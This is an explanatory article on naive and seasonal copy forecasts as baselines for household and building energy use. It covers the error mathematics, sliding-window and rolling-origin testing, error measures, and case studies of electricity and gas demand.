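# Naive and Seasonal Baselines for Household and Building Energy Forecasts, and How to Test Them with Sliding Windows

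## What naive forecasts and sliding windows are

A naive forecast predicts a future value by copying an earlier one. For an electricity or gas meter, this could be the last reading, or the reading from the same hour yesterday or last week. Naive forecasts have no parameters to estimate and need almost no computation, so researchers use them as the baseline for more elaborate models. Machine learning models that need months of data are often no more accurate than these baselines at forecasting the energy use of homes and buildings, or only slightly more accurate. Whether a study finds an improvement also depends on which past reading the researchers copied, how much past data they gave the model, and how they stepped through the calendar when testing it. One way to step through the calendar is to use a sliding window, where the model always learns from a recent stretch of data of the same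 length, and that stretch moves forward through time.

A household or building energy forecast predicts a meter's readings for the next day, week or month. The readings are hourly or daily, usually in kilowatt-hours (kWh). According to Neupane (2026), in *Forecasting Daily Household Electricity Demand in a Hot-Arid City*, utilities use forecasts for single homes to plan supply and to target offers to customers who will cut demand at busy times. Network operators need them to judge how close local transformers run to their limits, and households can use them to anticipate their bills. *Short Term Load Forecasts of Low Voltage Demand* (Haben, Giasemidis and colleagues, 2018) adds two more uses, controlling batteries and connecting small local generators.

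A single home is also the hardest unit to forecast. Across a city, thousands of decisions average out, so demand closely follows the weather and the calendar. A single home's demand also changes with every trip away and every heater left on overnight. In the studies that Haben and colleagues reviewed, average errors ranged from about 1.5 to 6 per cent for regions and from 7 to 85 per cent for individual households.

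### Copying one reading

Write y(t) for the reading in period t, and ŷ(t+h) for the forecast, issued at the end of period t, of the reading h periods later. The last-value forecast, also known as persistence, repeats the most recent reading for every future step:

ŷ(t+h) = y(t)

A seasonal naive forecast copies the reading from the same point in the previous cycle. If a cycle lasts m periods, the formula is

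ŷ(t+h) = y(t + h − m × ⌈h/m⌉)

where ⌈h/m⌉ stands for h/m rounded up to a whole number. With hourly readings, m = 24 gives the daily copy and m = 168 the weekly copy. With daily readings the weekly copy has m = 7, and m = 1 brings back the last-value forecast.

The rounding matters once the forecast reaches further than one cycle. At midnight at the end of Sunday, Wednesday's reading for 18:00 to 19:00 is the 67th hourly reading ahead. For the daily copy, 67/24 rounds up to 3, so the formula goes back 72 hours from the target and uses Sunday evening's reading. It can't use Tuesday evening's because Tuesday hasn't happened yet. The weekly copy goes back 168 hours, to the previous Wednesday. A daily copy therefore keeps repeating the last 24 observed hours, and ChandraMohan (2026) builds it this way for forecasts a week ahead in *How Seasonal Reference Choice Changes the Apparent Gains of Chronos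 Models*. The shorter formula y(t+h−m), which Haben and colleagues print, gives the same answer only while h is no larger than m.

Hourly energy use tends to have both a daily and a weekly rhythm, so a naive forecast could copy either the last observed day or the same day last week, and the better choice isn't obvious. An office's energy use on Monday looks little like its use on Sunday, so one of ChandraMohan's baselines, borrowed from electricity price forecasting, copies last week for Saturdays, Sundays and Mondays and the last observed day otherwise. Haben and colleagues compared the plain copies on 100 low-voltage feeders (cables that mostly serve a few dozen homes each) in the English town of Bracknell. In forecasts up to four days ahead, the weekly copy was off by 18.7 per cent on average and the daily copy by 20.3 per cent. The best fitted model, which used a year of training data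 to regress the load on its own past values, was off by 14.6 per cent. That is about a fifth less error than the weekly copy, and a plain average over the same hour in past weeks achieved much of that reduction.

### Why a copy is hard to beat

A short derivation explains when copying works. Take a stationary series, meaning one whose mean μ, standard deviation s and autocorrelations stay the same over time. The autocorrelation at lag k, here r, is the correlation between the series and itself k steps earlier. A copy from k periods back misses by y(t) − y(t−k). Both readings have the same mean, so the misses average out to zero, and the mean squared error is simply the variance of the difference:

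s² + s² − 2rs² = 2s²(1 − r)

The square root of this is the root mean squared error, or RMSE:

RMSE of the copy = s√(2(1 − r))

The 2 comes from the copied reading, which has a random deviation of its own, as large on average as that of the reading it is meant to predict. Only the correlation between them cancels some of it. A forecast that always predicts the mean μ has a mean squared error of s², so the copy is more accurate only if 2(1 − r) is below 1, which requires r above 0.5. With no correlation, the copy's RMSE is √2 times that of the mean, or 41 per cent larger. Weather forecasters see this at long range, where, as *Prediction Beyond the Medium Range with an Atmosphere-Ocean Model* (2024) notes, the error of persistence levels off at exactly that multiple.

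There is a better use of the same old reading, which is to move it part of the way back towards the mean. Voyant, Notton and colleagues (2022), in *Benchmarks for Solar Radiation Time Series Forecasting*, derive the best linear mix:

ŷ = r × y(t−k) + (1 − r) × μ

The mix's mean squared error is s²(1 − r²). This is (1 + r)/2 times the copy's error of 2s²(1 − r), so the mix has a smaller squared error than the copy unless r equals 1. Murphy (1992), in *Climatology, persistence, and their linear combination as standards of reference*, pointed out that meteorologists had known these results for more than thirty years but had mostly ignored them when choosing a baseline.

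Some invented numbers make it concrete. A home uses 20 kWh a day on average with a standard deviation of 8 kWh, and its autocorrelation at a lag of one day is 0.7. Yesterday it used 30 kWh. The copy predicts 30, the mean predicts 20, and the best mix predicts 0.7 × 30 + 0.3 × 20 = 27. Over many days the copy has an RMSE of 8 × √0.6 = 6.2 kWh, the mean 8.0 kWh and the mix 8 × √0.51 = 5.7 kWh. For other values of r, with errors in multiples of s:

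| Autocorrelation r | RMSE of the copy | RMSE of the best mix | Squared error of the mix ÷ that of the copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.41 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 0.2 | 1.26 | 0.98 | 0.60 |
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| 0.7 | 0.77 | 0.71 | 0.85 |
| 0.9 | 0.45 | 0.44 | 0.95 |

The bottom row shows why copies have a reputation for being hard to beat. At r = 0.9, the best linear use of the copied reading lowers the RMSE by only about 2.5 per cent. A model that does much better than that has to use other information, from other past readings, the weather or the calendar.

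Single homes often sit much higher up the table. Neupane plotted the autocorrelations of daily readings from three homes in Erbil, Iraq. In two of them, r stays near the break-even point of 0.5 for the first two weeks of lags. In the third, which uses the least electricity, r is between 0.1 and 0.3, so by the formula the copy's RMSE is 18 to 34 per cent higher than the mean's. Groups of homes are easier to forecast by copying. Haben and colleagues found that larger feeders tend to have a much stronger autocorrelation at 168 hours than small ones.

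The same threshold applies to R², a statistic often reported in machine learning papers. R² is 1 minus the squared error divided by the variance of the actual readings. For a copy of a stationary series, this equals 2r − 1, which is negative whenever r is below 0.5. *An Empirical Benchmark of Deep Time-Series Models for Smart Meter Energy Forecasting* (2026) reports a negative R² for its seasonal copy on the Pecan Street collection of household data. A classical statistical model did no better on the same data, so a copy that does worse than the mean can also be a sign that the meter readings are very erratic.

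Real meters break the assumptions of the derivation, in ways that sometimes favour the copy and sometimes don't.

The most important assumption is that the mean stays constant. Energy use shifts as heating seasons start and end and people move in and out, and yesterday's reading reflects the current level while a three-year mean does not. A random walk is the extreme case, because each reading equals the previous one plus fresh noise and there is no fixed mean to return to. Hewamalage, Ackermann and Bergmeir (2022) note in *Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists* that the last-value forecast is then the best possible one, and that any model that appears to beat it has done so by chance. The forecasting textbook chapter *Low-hanging fruit* makes the same point about seasonal data. If each reading equals the one a cycle earlier plus noise, no forecast beats repeating the value from a cycle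 earlier. Most homes are somewhere between a random walk and a stationary series. Neupane describes the two Erbil homes with the higher autocorrelation as noisy from day to day around a level that drifts slowly.

In hourly data, part of the correlation at 24 hours comes from the regular shape of the day, with low use at night and a peak in the evening. A forecaster can learn that shape without copying the previous day. Suppose the shape accounts for 60 per cent of the variance, and the remaining 40 per cent has an autocorrelation of only 0.25 from one day to the next. The overall r is then 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.7, well above the break-even value of 0.5, and the daily copy has a squared error of 0.6s². That is lower than the s² from forecasting the overall mean, but higher than the 0.4s² from forecasting the average for each hour of the day. For this reason Voyant and colleagues remove the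 seasonal cycle before they apply their formulas. Anyone who uses the 0.5 rule on an hourly meter should do the same and compute r on what is left.

The value of r also depends on the lag. For a last-value forecast the lag is the horizon, so r usually falls as the forecast reaches further ahead. For sunlight, *Intra-day solar irradiation forecast using RLS filters and satellite images* (2020) describes a horizon beyond which the long-run average is the better baseline. Calculating the best mix requires exact values of μ and r, but in practice forecasters estimate both from limited data. This argument also concerns only squared errors. The break-even point is the same for absolute errors if the readings follow a bell curve, but it can shift if they are skewed, as household readings usually are.

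### Origins, horizons and training windows

The forecast origin is the time when a forecast is made. The forecast may use only data observed up to then, and a test that uses later data has data leakage. The horizon is how far ahead of the origin the forecast reaches, for example 24 hours. Unlike a naive forecast, which copies past values, a model also needs a training window, which is the stretch of past data used to fit it at a given origin.

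In the simplest test, the researcher fits the model on the data before a single date, called the origin, and scores its forecasts on the data that follow. Svetunkov (2025) points out in *Rolling Origin* that an outlier or a sudden change of level just after the origin can make a poor model look better than a good one. A rolling-origin evaluation issues forecasts from many successive origins and pools their errors. Svetunkov's example has 25 observations, with forecasts one to three steps ahead from each of eight origins, the 15th observation to the 22nd. This gives eight errors for each of the three steps, where a single origin would give one.

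The stride is the distance between one origin and the next. As the origin moves, a sliding training window keeps its length by dropping its oldest data, while an expanding window keeps all its data and grows. The table shows both for daily readings that begin on 1 January, with a first training window of 28 days, a horizon of 7 days and a stride of 7 days.

| Origin (end of day) | Sliding window | Expanding window | Days forecast |
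|---|---|---|---|
| 28 January | 1–28 January | 1–28 January | 29 January – 4 February |
| 4 February | 8 January – 4 February | 1 January – 4 February | 5–11 February |
| 11 February | 15 January – 11 February | 1 January – 11 February | 12–18 February |

*Yield Curve Forecasting using Machine Learning and Econometrics* (2026) writes the first window as [0, w], which becomes [s, w+s] when it slides and [0, w+s] when it expands, where s is now the stride. Hewamalage and colleagues recommend expanding windows for short series, where all the data is needed. Dropping old data makes little difference to methods that already give it little weight, such as exponential smoothing, but it can help machine learning models that weight a training example from two years ago the same as one from last week.

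The stride equals the horizon in the table, so each test day gets one forecast. With a stride of one day, most test days would get seven, from seven different origins. This would give many more errors to average, but the amount of evidence would grow much less. ChandraMohan moved the origin one hour at a time through six-week test periods, which gave 840 origins in each complete test. Because the week-long forecasts overlap so heavily, he counts only about five independent week-long blocks per test.

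Whether to refit the model, or estimate its parameters again as new data arrive, is a separate decision. At a new origin, the researcher can refit the model or keep its parameters and only give it the latest readings. According to Hewamalage and colleagues, users of classical statistical methods usually refit at every origin, while users of machine learning models refit only occasionally. *Analyzing the retraining frequency of global forecasting models* (2025) varies the interval between refits, from refitting at every origin to never refitting. A naive forecast has no parameters, but it uses the newest readings at every origin, so the comparison is unfair if the model doesn't receive them too.

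### Three meanings of "sliding window"

The term "sliding window" causes confusion because authors use it for three different operations. One is choosing the training data, as with the 28-day stretch in the table. Another is moving the test origin forward, which is called rolling-origin evaluation, walk-forward testing or time series cross-validation. A test with an expanding training window also moves the origin, so it has a sliding window in the second sense but not the first.

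People who work with neural networks often use "sliding window" in another sense, to mean cutting one long series into many short training examples. With 28 daily readings and an input length of 7, the first example has days 1 to 7 as inputs and day 8 as the target. The next has days 2 to 8 as inputs and day 9 as the target, and so on, for 21 examples. If the network predicts seven days at once, the first example pairs days 1 to 7 with days 8 to 14, and the series yields 15 examples. *An Empirical Benchmark of Deep Time-Series Models for Smart Meter Energy Forecasting* varies both the input length and the prediction length of windows of this kind.

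So "a sliding window of 168 hours" might describe a model trained on only one week of data, or a network trained on two years of data that uses the latest week as input for each forecast. These are very different models to compare with a weekly copy. Cutting the series into examples also does not determine how the model is tested. If the researcher shuffles the examples before dividing them into training and test sets, the model learns from readings that come after the ones it has to predict. Hewamalage and colleagues accept shuffling under narrow conditions (a stationary series and a well-fitted model that uses only past readings), and advise keeping the examples in time order when the behaviour of the series changes.

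### Measuring the error

Four invented readings are enough to show how the usual error measures work and how they can disagree. All values are in kWh.

| | Day 1 | Day 2 | Day 3 | Day 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual reading | 10 | 16 | 2 | 12 |
| Model | 12 | 14 | 6 | 12 |
| Weekly copy | 11 | 12 | 5 | 14 |

The mean absolute error (MAE) averages the sizes of the errors. The model's errors are 2, 2, 4 and 0 kWh, so its MAE is 2.0 kWh. The copy's are 1, 4, 3 and 2 kWh, so its MAE is 2.5 kWh. The root mean squared error (RMSE) is the square root of the average squared error, so large errors count for more. It is √(24/4) = 2.4 kWh for the model and √(30/4) = 2.7 kWh for the copy. As Hewamalage and colleagues explain, the mean of the possible outcomes minimises squared errors, while the median minimises absolute errors. Household use has a long upper tail, which pulls the mean above the median,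 so a model trained on squared errors will tend to forecast too high for a test that uses the MAE.

The mean absolute percentage error (MAPE) divides each miss by the actual reading before averaging. The model's errors are 20, 12.5, 200 and 0 per cent, an average of 58.1 per cent. The copy's are 10, 25, 150 and 16.7 per cent, an average of 50.4 per cent. The ranking reverses because of day 3 alone, when the model missed a reading of 2 kWh by 4 kWh. Haben and colleagues warn that a few small loads can have this effect. The MAPE is undefined when a reading is zero, and Neupane's data contain 90 days on which a home's meter recorded exactly zero.

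Hyndman and Koehler (2006) proposed a way round the problem in *Another look at measures of forecast accuracy*. Their mean absolute scaled error (MASE) divides the MAE by the error that a naive forecast makes on the training data. If the weekly copy missed by 1.6 kWh on average during the training window, the model's MASE is 2.0/1.6 = 1.25 and the copy's is 2.5/1.6 = 1.56. The model's MASE is above 1 even though it is more accurate than the copy on the test days, because those days were harder to forecast than the training period. Long horizons can have a similar effect. The original version scales by the error of a last-value forecast one step ahead, and Hewamalage and colleagues point out that a forecast of many steps can score far above 1 merely because its task is harder.

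The relative error avoids this by dividing the model's error by the naive forecast's error on the same test points. Here it is 2.0/2.5 = 0.80 with the MAE and 2.4/2.7 = 0.89 with the RMSE. A value below 1 means the model has the smaller error. This is the most direct measure of whether a model beats a copy, but it depends on which copy is in the denominator. ChandraMohan demonstrates this with Chronos-Bolt, a pretrained forecasting model, which is a large network trained on many unrelated series and applied to a new one without further training. In one zone of the Moroccan city of Tetouan, its MAE was 543.8 against 921.0 for the weekly copy, a relative error of 0.59. He then replaced the weekly copy with the baseline that had done best on an earlier stretch of data, chosen from a daily copy, a weekly copy and two mixtures of them. That baseline had an MAE of 607.4, so the relative error rose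 to 0.90 although the model's forecasts were unchanged. Across 30 tests of day-ahead forecasts, the same switch reduced the model's median gain from 36.1 to 18.4 per cent.

The ratio is also meaningless when the copy is almost always right. At one of ChandraMohan's Portuguese meters, 99.4 per cent of the hourly readings in 2014 exactly equal the reading a week earlier. The weekly copy's error there is at or near zero, so even a model with tiny errors gets an enormous relative error, or an undefined one if the copy's error is exactly zero.

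## Two homes, 2014: repeating the last reading

In 2014 few researchers had tested short-term forecasts on single homes. In *Household Electricity Demand Forecasting*, Veit, Goebel and colleagues (2014) tried four standard methods on one home in Bavaria and one in the United States, with very little data from each. They concluded that without further refinement the methods "rarely beat" the last-value forecast. This fits the German home, where the load barely moved for much of the day, but in the US home the methods beat the last-value forecast more often than not in the main test.

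### Two very different loads

In the Bavarian home, researchers from the Technical University of Munich (TUM) had put sensors on the fridge, the washing machine, office and entertainment devices, and the lights in three rooms. The series is the sum of those sensors' readings, not the reading of a main meter. It averaged 44 watts on weekdays, or about 1.1 kWh a day, and 70 per cent of the readings were between 25 and 30 watts.

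The US home is house 1 of the Reference Energy Disaggregation Data Set (REDD). Kolter and Johnson created the data set to help researchers identify running appliances from a home's total electricity signal. They monitored homes around Boston, recording each circuit about every three seconds, but when they wrote *REDD*, they had only 119 days of data from ten homes combined. House 1's appliances included a dishwasher, a microwave and a washer-dryer. Its load averaged 260 watts on weekdays and 389 watts at weekends, with a standard deviation well above the mean in both cases.

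Veit and colleagues filled gaps of up to two hours in both records by linear interpolation. For the sliding-window tests, they kept the longest stretch of each record without a longer gap. This left about six weeks of the almost nine months of German data (20 February to 5 April 2013) and two weeks of the US data (18 April to 2 May 2011).

### Four models, fitted on three to seven days

All four models forecast a home's load from its own past readings, without weather data. ARIMA uses a weighted sum of recent readings and recent forecast errors. BATS and TBATS are forms of exponential smoothing. They keep running estimates of the current level and the daily pattern, and update both with each new reading. TBATS builds the pattern out of sine waves. The fourth model was a neural network with one hidden layer. Veit and colleagues trained it to predict one step ahead, so for longer horizons it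 had to use its own forecasts as inputs.

Veit and colleagues averaged the readings over 15, 30 or 60 minutes and forecast from 15 minutes to 24 hours ahead. The sliding training windows were 3, 5 or 7 days long and moved forward 24 hours at a time. These tests, together with some that grouped days by weekday, produced 16,038 forecasts. The table shows the sliding-window results for hourly readings, taken from the two-page version they published at a conference. Values are MAPE in per cent, with a column for each horizon.

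| | German home, 1 h | 3 h | 12 h | 24 h | US home, 1 h | 3 h | 12 h | 24 h |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last value | 10 | 13 | 29 | 29 | 60 | 83 | 103 | 117 |
| ARIMA | 30 | 44 | 55 | 50 | 51 | 66 | 84 | 117 |
| BATS | 17 | 25 | 42 | 33 | 59 | 74 | 69 | 92 |
| TBATS | 22 | 26 | 45 | 32 | 63 | 81 | 74 | 96 |
| Neural network | 42 | 46 | 68 | 50 | 52 | 50 | 55 | 102 |

The claim that models "rarely beat" the last value applies mostly to the German home, where the last value won all 16 comparisons with a model. In the US home it won one and tied one, and the models won the other 14. The difference between the homes is slightly less clear with finer readings. With half-hourly data from the German home, TBATS beat the last value a day ahead, with an error of 30 per cent against 34. With 15-minute data from the US home, the last value was the best forecast half an hour ahead and almost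 level with the best models at one hour.

### Grouping days by weekday

Veit and colleagues also joined all the Mondays into one series, all the Tuesdays into another, and so on, then fitted each model on three days from a series to forecast the next. With this grouping, the last-value forecast had a weekday error of 7.2 per cent in the German home, compared with 10.6 for the neural network, 11.9 for TBATS, 16.1 for BATS and 32.3 for ARIMA.

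Grouping often reduced the models' errors. ARIMA's average error fell from 93.9 to 76.3 per cent in the US home, but stayed at about 43 per cent in the German home. Forecasting each appliance separately and adding up the forecasts reduced the German home's error to 28.7 per cent, which is still much higher than the error from repeating the last reading.

But the last-value forecast improved too, and by more than most of the models. With hourly readings from the US home, its day-ahead error fell from 117 to 46 per cent, lower than that of any model. This forecast doesn't learn from training data, so the gain must come from which reading it copied and which days were in the test. The US data had only four of each weekday, and three were used for training, which left one test day per weekday.

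The time of day may matter too. The US series begins at 22:00 GMT, which is 6 p.m. in Boston. If the first window starts there, a stride of exactly 24 hours puts every origin at 6 p.m., and the day-ahead last-value forecast repeats an early-evening load through the night. Grouping by calendar day would move the origin to another hour. Some of the models' improvement probably has the same causes, so it's hard to know how much they gained from learning on similar days.

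### What a week of data can't teach

A seven-day window contains only one Monday, so a model fitted on it can't distinguish what is typical of Mondays from what happened on that one. A three-day window may contain no weekend at all. The software also made weekly cycles hard to model. The neural network needed at least two full cycles of data, or 14 days for a weekly cycle, which is the entire length of the US series. The ARIMA function accepts cycles of up to 350 readings, but it usually runs out of memory above about 200, according to OTexts' *Dynamic harmonic regression*, a chapter of an online forecasting textbook. A weekly cycle has 672 readings at 15-minute resolution and 336 at half-hourly resolution.

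That leaves the daily cycle, for which a three-day window has three examples of each hour. Hyndman and Kostenko (2007), in *Minimum Sample Size requirements for Seasonal Forecasting Models*, warn that the bare minimum of data for a seasonal model doesn't ensure a good estimate of the seasonal pattern, and that noisier series need more. As a rough calculation for the US home, if weekday load at a given hour varied as much from day to day as the load does overall, its standard deviation would be 376 watts. The average of three readings would then have a standard error of 376/√3 = 217 watts, on a mean load of 260 watts. With seven readings, the standard error would be 142 watts. The true figures are lower because part of the overall variation is the daily pattern itself, but a model with so few examples will still mistake a good deal of noise for that pattern. The last-value forecast avoids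 this problem because it doesn't estimate a pattern.

Veit and colleagues found that longer windows reduced errors in the US home, with a p-value below 0.0001, but made no difference in the German one. The direction of the US effect is plausible, but the p-value means little because the significance test treats errors scored on the same few readings as independent. The reported degrees of freedom correspond to about 2,400 errors, yet only 11 days of the US series remain after a three-day training window. Each of those days supplied up to 90 errors per window length, from five methods at 18 combinations of resolution and horizon.

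The three window lengths also seem to have been tested on different days. Only seven days remain after a seven-day window, and scoring all three lengths on just those days would give at most 7 × 3 × 90 = 1,890 errors. The shorter windows must therefore have been tested on extra days near the start of the series, which may have been harder or easier to forecast. The last-value forecast can show whether this affected the results, because it is the same whatever the window length. Any change in its error between window lengths comes from the test days.

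### The copy that nobody tried

The last-value forecast was the only baseline. It is a sensible choice for the next 15 minutes but a weak one for the next 24 hours, because it predicts the same value for night, morning and evening. A daily copy, which repeats the previous day's readings, would at least have varied with the time of day. In the US home, the models beat the last-value forecast a day ahead, with errors of 92 to 102 per cent against 117, but they might not have beaten a daily copy.

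The design puts the models at a disadvantage by training them on very short windows, but it may also make them look better than they are at long horizons, because it has no baseline that repeats the reading from the same time the day before. It could also have included a baseline that repeats the reading from a week earlier, which needs only one week of past readings.

### Percentage errors at 28 watts

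In the German home, MAPE mainly measures how well a forecast matches the quiet hours, when the readings MAPE divides by are smallest. For example, nine invented readings of 28 watts and one of 188 average 44 watts, like the real home on weekdays. One forecast is 28 watts throughout, as a last-value forecast issued in a quiet hour would be. The other is 44 watts throughout, which a model might predict if it had learned only the average.

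| | MAPE | MAE | RMSE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast of 28 W | 8.5% | 16.0 W | 50.6 W |
| Forecast of 44 W | 59.1% | 28.8 W | 48.0 W |

The forecast of 44 watts has about seven times the MAPE of the forecast of 28 watts. But its RMSE is slightly lower, and it gets the total energy exactly right, while the forecast of 28 watts is 36 per cent too low. The MAPE differs so much because the higher forecast is 16 watts too high in every quiet hour, an error of 57 per cent each time, while the lower forecast misses the peak by 85 per cent only once. A forecast that is too low can't have an error above 100 per cent unless it goes below zero, but there is no limit for one that is too high.

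This probably exaggerates the last value's lead in the German home, but it may not account for the whole lead, since the 28-watt forecast also does better on MAE in the example. Veit and colleagues report only MAPE, so their results don't show how the methods would rank by error in watts.

Changing to RMSE doesn't solve everything. Haben, Arora and colleagues (2021) caution in *Review of Low Voltage Load Forecasting* that both measures may be uninformative for single homes because of a double penalty. If a model correctly predicts that the washing machine will run but puts it an hour late, both measures count one error for the peak it missed and another for the peak that never came. A flat forecast incurs only the first error, and a last-value forecast is always flat beyond the first step.

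### Eighteen more German homes

Two members of the 2014 group tested the last-value forecast again on a larger sample. In *Real-time Load Prediction with High Velocity Smart Home Data Stream*, Doblander, Strohbach and colleagues (2017) used 18 homes from a pilot project in Saarlouis, with 116 to 251 usable days each. They refitted the models for every forecast on a sliding window of 14 days. Their series were again sums of plug-sensor readings, which they describe as spikier than a whole home's load.

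This time four of the ten models, all support vector machines, clearly beat the last value at one hour ahead, at least by MAPE. The other six, mostly decision trees, did worse than the last value. One of the four, a support vector regression (a method that ignores small errors when fitting), had a median error across homes of 39.6 per cent, compared with 73.2 per cent for the last value. Some of the homes often used nothing at night, which makes MAPE unreliable, so Doblander and colleagues also divided the RMSE by the root mean square of the actual readings. On that measure the same model scored 86.1 and the last value 94.5, a 9 per cent reduction in error instead of the 46 per cent reduction by MAPE. MAPE therefore overstated the model's advantage here, whereas in the German home of 2014 it probably made repeating the last reading look better than it was.

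A forecast of zero at every step would score 100 on the second measure, so neither method was much better than predicting that the home would use no electricity. At 15 minutes ahead, repeating the last value still beat the support vector models, scoring 79 against about 91, but a regression tree did better, at 71.

The 2014 results support a narrower claim than "rarely beat". When a home's load is flat most of the time, it is hard to improve on the last reading with an untuned model trained on only a few days of data, especially over the next hour or so. Veit and colleagues acknowledge that two homes can't show how common such loads are. Their results also don't show whether a model trained on months of data could beat a daily or weekly copy.

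The difficulty with short histories recurs in later work. ChandraMohan fitted two common models, a penalised linear regression and a set of boosted decision trees, on 28 or 84 days of recent forecast origins. Excluding the near-constant Portuguese meter, whichever model had done better on earlier data lost to a well-chosen seasonal copy in 19 of 26 day-ahead tests. For households, networks trained on up to six months of data in *Load Forecasting for Households and Energy Communities* (2025) lost to a copy, but Neupane's leading models, some of them pretrained on other series, beat a weekly copy in all 38 homes.

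## Household gas in Turkey: how many weeks of past data to use

In the 2014 study of two homes, longer training windows either reduced the error or made no difference. Akpınar and Yumuşak (2017), in *Naive forecasting of household natural gas consumption with sliding window approach*, found the opposite for gas. A regression fitted on all past data had seven times the error of one fitted on the latest six weeks, and four weeks worked better than six. This is probably because heating makes gas use depend on the temperature in winter but hardly at all in summer. Heating also determines which past reading is worth using as a naive forecast.

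### Gas use follows the temperature

Homes use gas for cooking and hot water all year, but most of it goes on heating. Fabbiani, Marziali and De Nicolao (2020), in *Forecasting residential gas demand*, plotted eleven years of daily residential demand in Italy against the temperature. Demand falls in a nearly straight line as the day gets warmer, up to about 18 °C, and is flat above that. Forecasters therefore count heating degrees, the number of degrees by which a day's average temperature T falls short of 18 °C:

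H = max(18 − T, 0)

A day at 8 °C has 10 heating degrees and a day at 21 °C has none. The correlation between heating degrees and Italian demand is 0.97.

Electricity use is more regular than gas use where few people heat with electricity. In *Forecasting Models for Daily Natural Gas Consumption Considering Periodic Variations*, Yükseltan, Yücekaya and colleagues (2020) report having fitted Turkey's total electricity use to within 3 to 4 per cent using only yearly, weekly and daily cycles. The same approach failed for gas in Turkish cities. Heating hid every other pattern in winter, and the difference between weekdays and weekends appeared only in summer.

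### What a copy misses in a cold snap

Suppose a home's daily gas use is a fixed base b plus a kWh for each heating degree:

y(t) = b + a × H(t)

Subtracting the copied reading cancels the base, which leaves only the change in the weather:

miss of the daily copy = a × [H(t) − H(t−1)]

miss of the weekly copy = a × [H(t) − H(t−7)]

Gas suppliers often can't use the reading from the day before the target day. Akpınar, Adak and Yumuşak (2017), in *Day-Ahead Natural Gas Demand Forecasting Using Optimized ABC-Based Neural Network*, explain that a Turkish forecast for 22 April, made on 21 April, has readings only up to 20 April, because the 21st isn't over. In Slovenia, according to Potočnik and Govekar in *Practical results of forecasting for the natural gas market*, distributors submit a forecast at about 9 a.m. for the gas day that starts at 8 a.m. the next day, so their newest complete reading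 is also two days older than the target. A forecast that copies the newest reading then misses by a × [H(t) − H(t−2)], while one that copies the reading from a week before the target is unaffected.

An invented home uses 10 kWh of gas a day, plus 5 kWh for each heating degree. The temperature held steady at 8 °C during the previous week. A positive error means the forecast was too low.

| | Temperature | Heating degrees | Gas use (kWh) | Miss, 1 day back | Miss, 2 days back | Miss, 7 days back |
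|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 8 °C | 10 | 60 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Tuesday | 4 °C | 14 | 80 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Wednesday | 0 °C | 18 | 100 | 20 | 40 | 40 |
| Thursday | −2 °C | 20 | 110 | 10 | 30 | 50 |
| Friday | 1 °C | 17 | 95 | −15 | −5 | 35 |
| Saturday | 6 °C | 12 | 70 | −25 | −40 | 10 |
| Sunday | 8 °C | 10 | 60 | −10 | −35 | 0 |

Over this week the MAE is 14 kWh for the daily copy, 24 kWh for the two-day copy and 22 kWh for the weekly copy. With a two-day delay, a test that stopped on the Sunday would therefore slightly favour the weekly copy. But if the following week is again a steady 8 °C, the weekly copy predicts a second cold snap and repeats all its errors with the opposite sign. The MAE over the fortnight is then 7 kWh for the daily copy, 13 kWh for the two-day copy and 22 kWh for the weekly copy, so the two-day copy is the better choice.

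Weather usually changes less in a day than in a week, which favours the daily copy. The calendar favours the weekly one. Let s be the standard deviation of the heating degrees and ρ₁ and ρ₇ their autocorrelations at one and seven days. By the formula for a copy's error, the weather adds 2a²s²(1 − ρ₁) to the mean squared error of the daily copy and 2a²s²(1 − ρ₇) to that of the weekly copy. If weekend use differs from weekday use by d, the daily copy also misses by d every Saturday and every Monday, which adds 2d²/7. The daily copy is therefore more accurate when

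d < a × s × √(7(ρ₁ − ρ₇))

In a winter with s = 4 degrees, ρ₁ = 0.8 and ρ₇ = 0.3, the right-hand side is 37 kWh for the invented home. Its weekend and weekday use would have to differ by more than that, which is over half a typical day's use, for the weekly copy to beat the daily copy. In summer s is close to zero, so even a small difference is enough. With a two-day delay, the daily copy matches a weekend day with a weekday on four days of the week instead of two, and if ρ₂ is 0.6 the threshold drops to about 20 kWh.

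The Italian data show both effects. The correlation (r) between one day's demand and the next is 0.988, and it rises to 0.995 when Fabbiani and colleagues exclude the Friday–Saturday and Sunday–Monday pairs. The squared error of a forecast that copies the previous day's demand is proportional to 1 − r, so those two pairs out of seven account for roughly 70 per cent of it. Readings seven days apart match closely in summer but differ more in winter, which Fabbiani and colleagues attribute to the weather changing from week to week.

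### Six weeks against a growing history

Akpınar and Yumuşak use multiple linear regression, a weighted sum of several inputs with weights estimated from past data. The word "naive" in their title doesn't refer to a copied reading, and their abstract gives errors only for regressions.

The forecasts cover household gas use one day ahead throughout 2012. "Household" probably means a regional total and not single homes, since the forecasts are for wholesale companies that pay penalties for large errors. Akpınar, Adak and Yumuşak built such a total for the province of Sakarya by subtracting the use of large customers with remote meters from all the gas entering the province. This left homes, small businesses and about a tenth of the industrial customers.

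In the main comparison, both regressions started from six weeks of data, one with an expanding window and the other with a sliding one. The sliding window had a MAPE of 8.1 per cent, and the expanding window's was seven times as high, or about 57 per cent.

Old data alone is unlikely to explain an error as large as 57 per cent. A more plausible cause is that a single straight line can't describe both winter and summer. The invented home shows why. On six days at 0, 6, 12, 18, 24 and 30 °C, it uses 100, 70, 40, 10, 10 and 10 kWh. The best-fitting line on temperature predicts 31 kWh at 18 °C, about three times the true figure, and −7 kWh at 30 °C. Its MAPE over the six days is 72 per cent, even though the home's gas use follows a regular rule. A line fitted only on the cold days would predict other cold days exactly. A six-week window mostly stays within one season, so it avoids the problem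 except in spring and autumn.

An earlier paper by the same two researchers supports this explanation. In *Estimating household natural gas consumption with multiple regression* (2013), they fitted one regression on all their data and got a MAPE of 55.1 per cent for 2012, almost the same as the expanding window's. They then divided the data into six groups, each with the same months from successive years, and fitted a regression on each, which reduced the MAPE to 14.4 per cent. Each regression still used data from earlier years, but only from the matching season.

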